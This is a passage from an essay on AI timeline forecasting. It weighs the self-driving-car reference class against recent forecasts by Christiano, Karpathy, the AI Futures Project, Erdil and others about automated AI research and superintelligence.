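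Using only these recent cases as the reference class would shorten almost every AI forecast, including some that are already very short. That would be the same mistake as forecasting all of AI from self-driving cars. Software can check proofs, and a failed proof doesn't injure passengers, so progress in mathematics is as poor a guide to household robots as progress in self-driving cars is to mathematics.

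### What AI can do and how much people use it

Most of the advances that arrived earlier than forecast were abilities, whereas self-driving cars were late as a product. The recent record only partly supports a general pattern in which forecasts put abilities too late and deployment too early.

Forecasters have recently underestimated both AI's abilities and its sales. Todd reports that most forecasters on his panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

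Most of the AI companies' revenue probably comes from tools that a person supervises, so it is more like revenue from driver assistance than from robotaxi rides. Carmakers sold driver assistance to millions of people while driverless cars were years behind schedule. Strong sales of supervised AI are therefore compatible with a long wait for AI that works alone. Patel himself thinks it is "totally wrong" that current models could already automate all white-collar work.

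Karpathy's rough guesses from October 2026 suggest that use of AI still lags far behind its ability. According to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), he thinks about 20 million of the world's 8 billion people use the leading models for complex projects, and perhaps 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. The same article cites a Microsoft estimate that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI at all in the second quarter of 2026.

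A forecaster can apply the self-driving case more sensibly by separating the time it takes to develop an AI ability from the time it then takes to have some effect in the physical world, as Mowshowitz (2026) does in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Someone might forecast in 2026 that AI will be able to run a warehouse in 2030 and will run most warehouses by 2034. Multiplying the whole eight years by 2.5 gives 2046, while multiplying only the four years of deployment gives 2040. The second answer seems more reasonable, though it is a little generous to AI because it leaves the development time unchanged, and technology caused most of Waymo's delay in reaching its first big city.

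### What forecasters expect now

Christiano has compared the two cases more carefully than any other forecaster. In July 2023, just after losing his bets, he gave transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033. By transformative AI, he meant systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. Self-driving cars' slow arrival had made him somewhat more sceptical, but he called this a small update, and it did not bring him below 30%.

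He also noticed that the car engineers had thought his odds were far too high, whereas in 2023 the AGI researchers he respected most thought 30% was too low. He had spent thousands of hours on AI, far more than on cars. Neither fact proves that the AI forecast is better, since researchers may be too enthusiastic about their own field.

By November 2026, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. His earlier forecast of a 30% chance over ten years implies about 3.5% a year if the chance is the same each year, so his estimate for the coming year is nearly ten times as high. The two milestones aren't identical, and he may always have thought the later years likelier. Even so, what he has learned about AI since 2023 has changed his forecast much more than self-driving cars did.

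Karpathy argued most strongly from self-driving cars, and his tone has also changed the most. On 26 December 2025, two months after he predicted a decade of work on agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on training its models. His forecast was about agents that could do an employee's job, so better coding tools don't refute it.

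The AI Futures Project uses a different kind of evidence. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

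The main evidence Lifland and colleagues use is a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

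They then extrapolated in several ways, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in 2027. One, which uses employees' reports of how much AI helps them, gives mid-2028. Another is a simple model by Tom Davidson, who had earlier used the history of AI research to estimate an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. His new model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep speeding up its own development through better software. None of these methods uses self-driving cars, or any other earlier technology, as a reference class.

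The group's forecasts have been unstable. It lengthened its timelines at the end of 2025, but by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. The sharp revision came less than three months later. Forecasters should be willing to change their minds, but such large changes suggest that the group had underestimated the uncertainty.

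Other people looked at the same METR report and changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development within three years, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. He set out this view in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), opposite Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of the same acceleration above 50%.

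| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | July 2023 | 30% for transformative AI by July 2033 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade until agents work like employees |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | About one in three for superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 |
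| Erdil | November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation |

The self-driving case is most relevant to what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured how fast AI is automating AI research, not how easily the resulting systems would become expert at everything else. People with longer timelines often expect that second step to be slow because it needs data from outside AI research. Driving companies had much the same trouble getting data on rare situations.

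Kokotajlo expects that weakness to disappear, because he thinks automated research would soon produce AI that learns quickly from many kinds of experience and so needs much less data. The history of self-driving cars can't rule this out, since people did nearly all of the research behind them. But it is a reason to forecast AI that can do AI research separately from AI that can do nearly everything, and to allow more time between the two than the AI Futures Project does.
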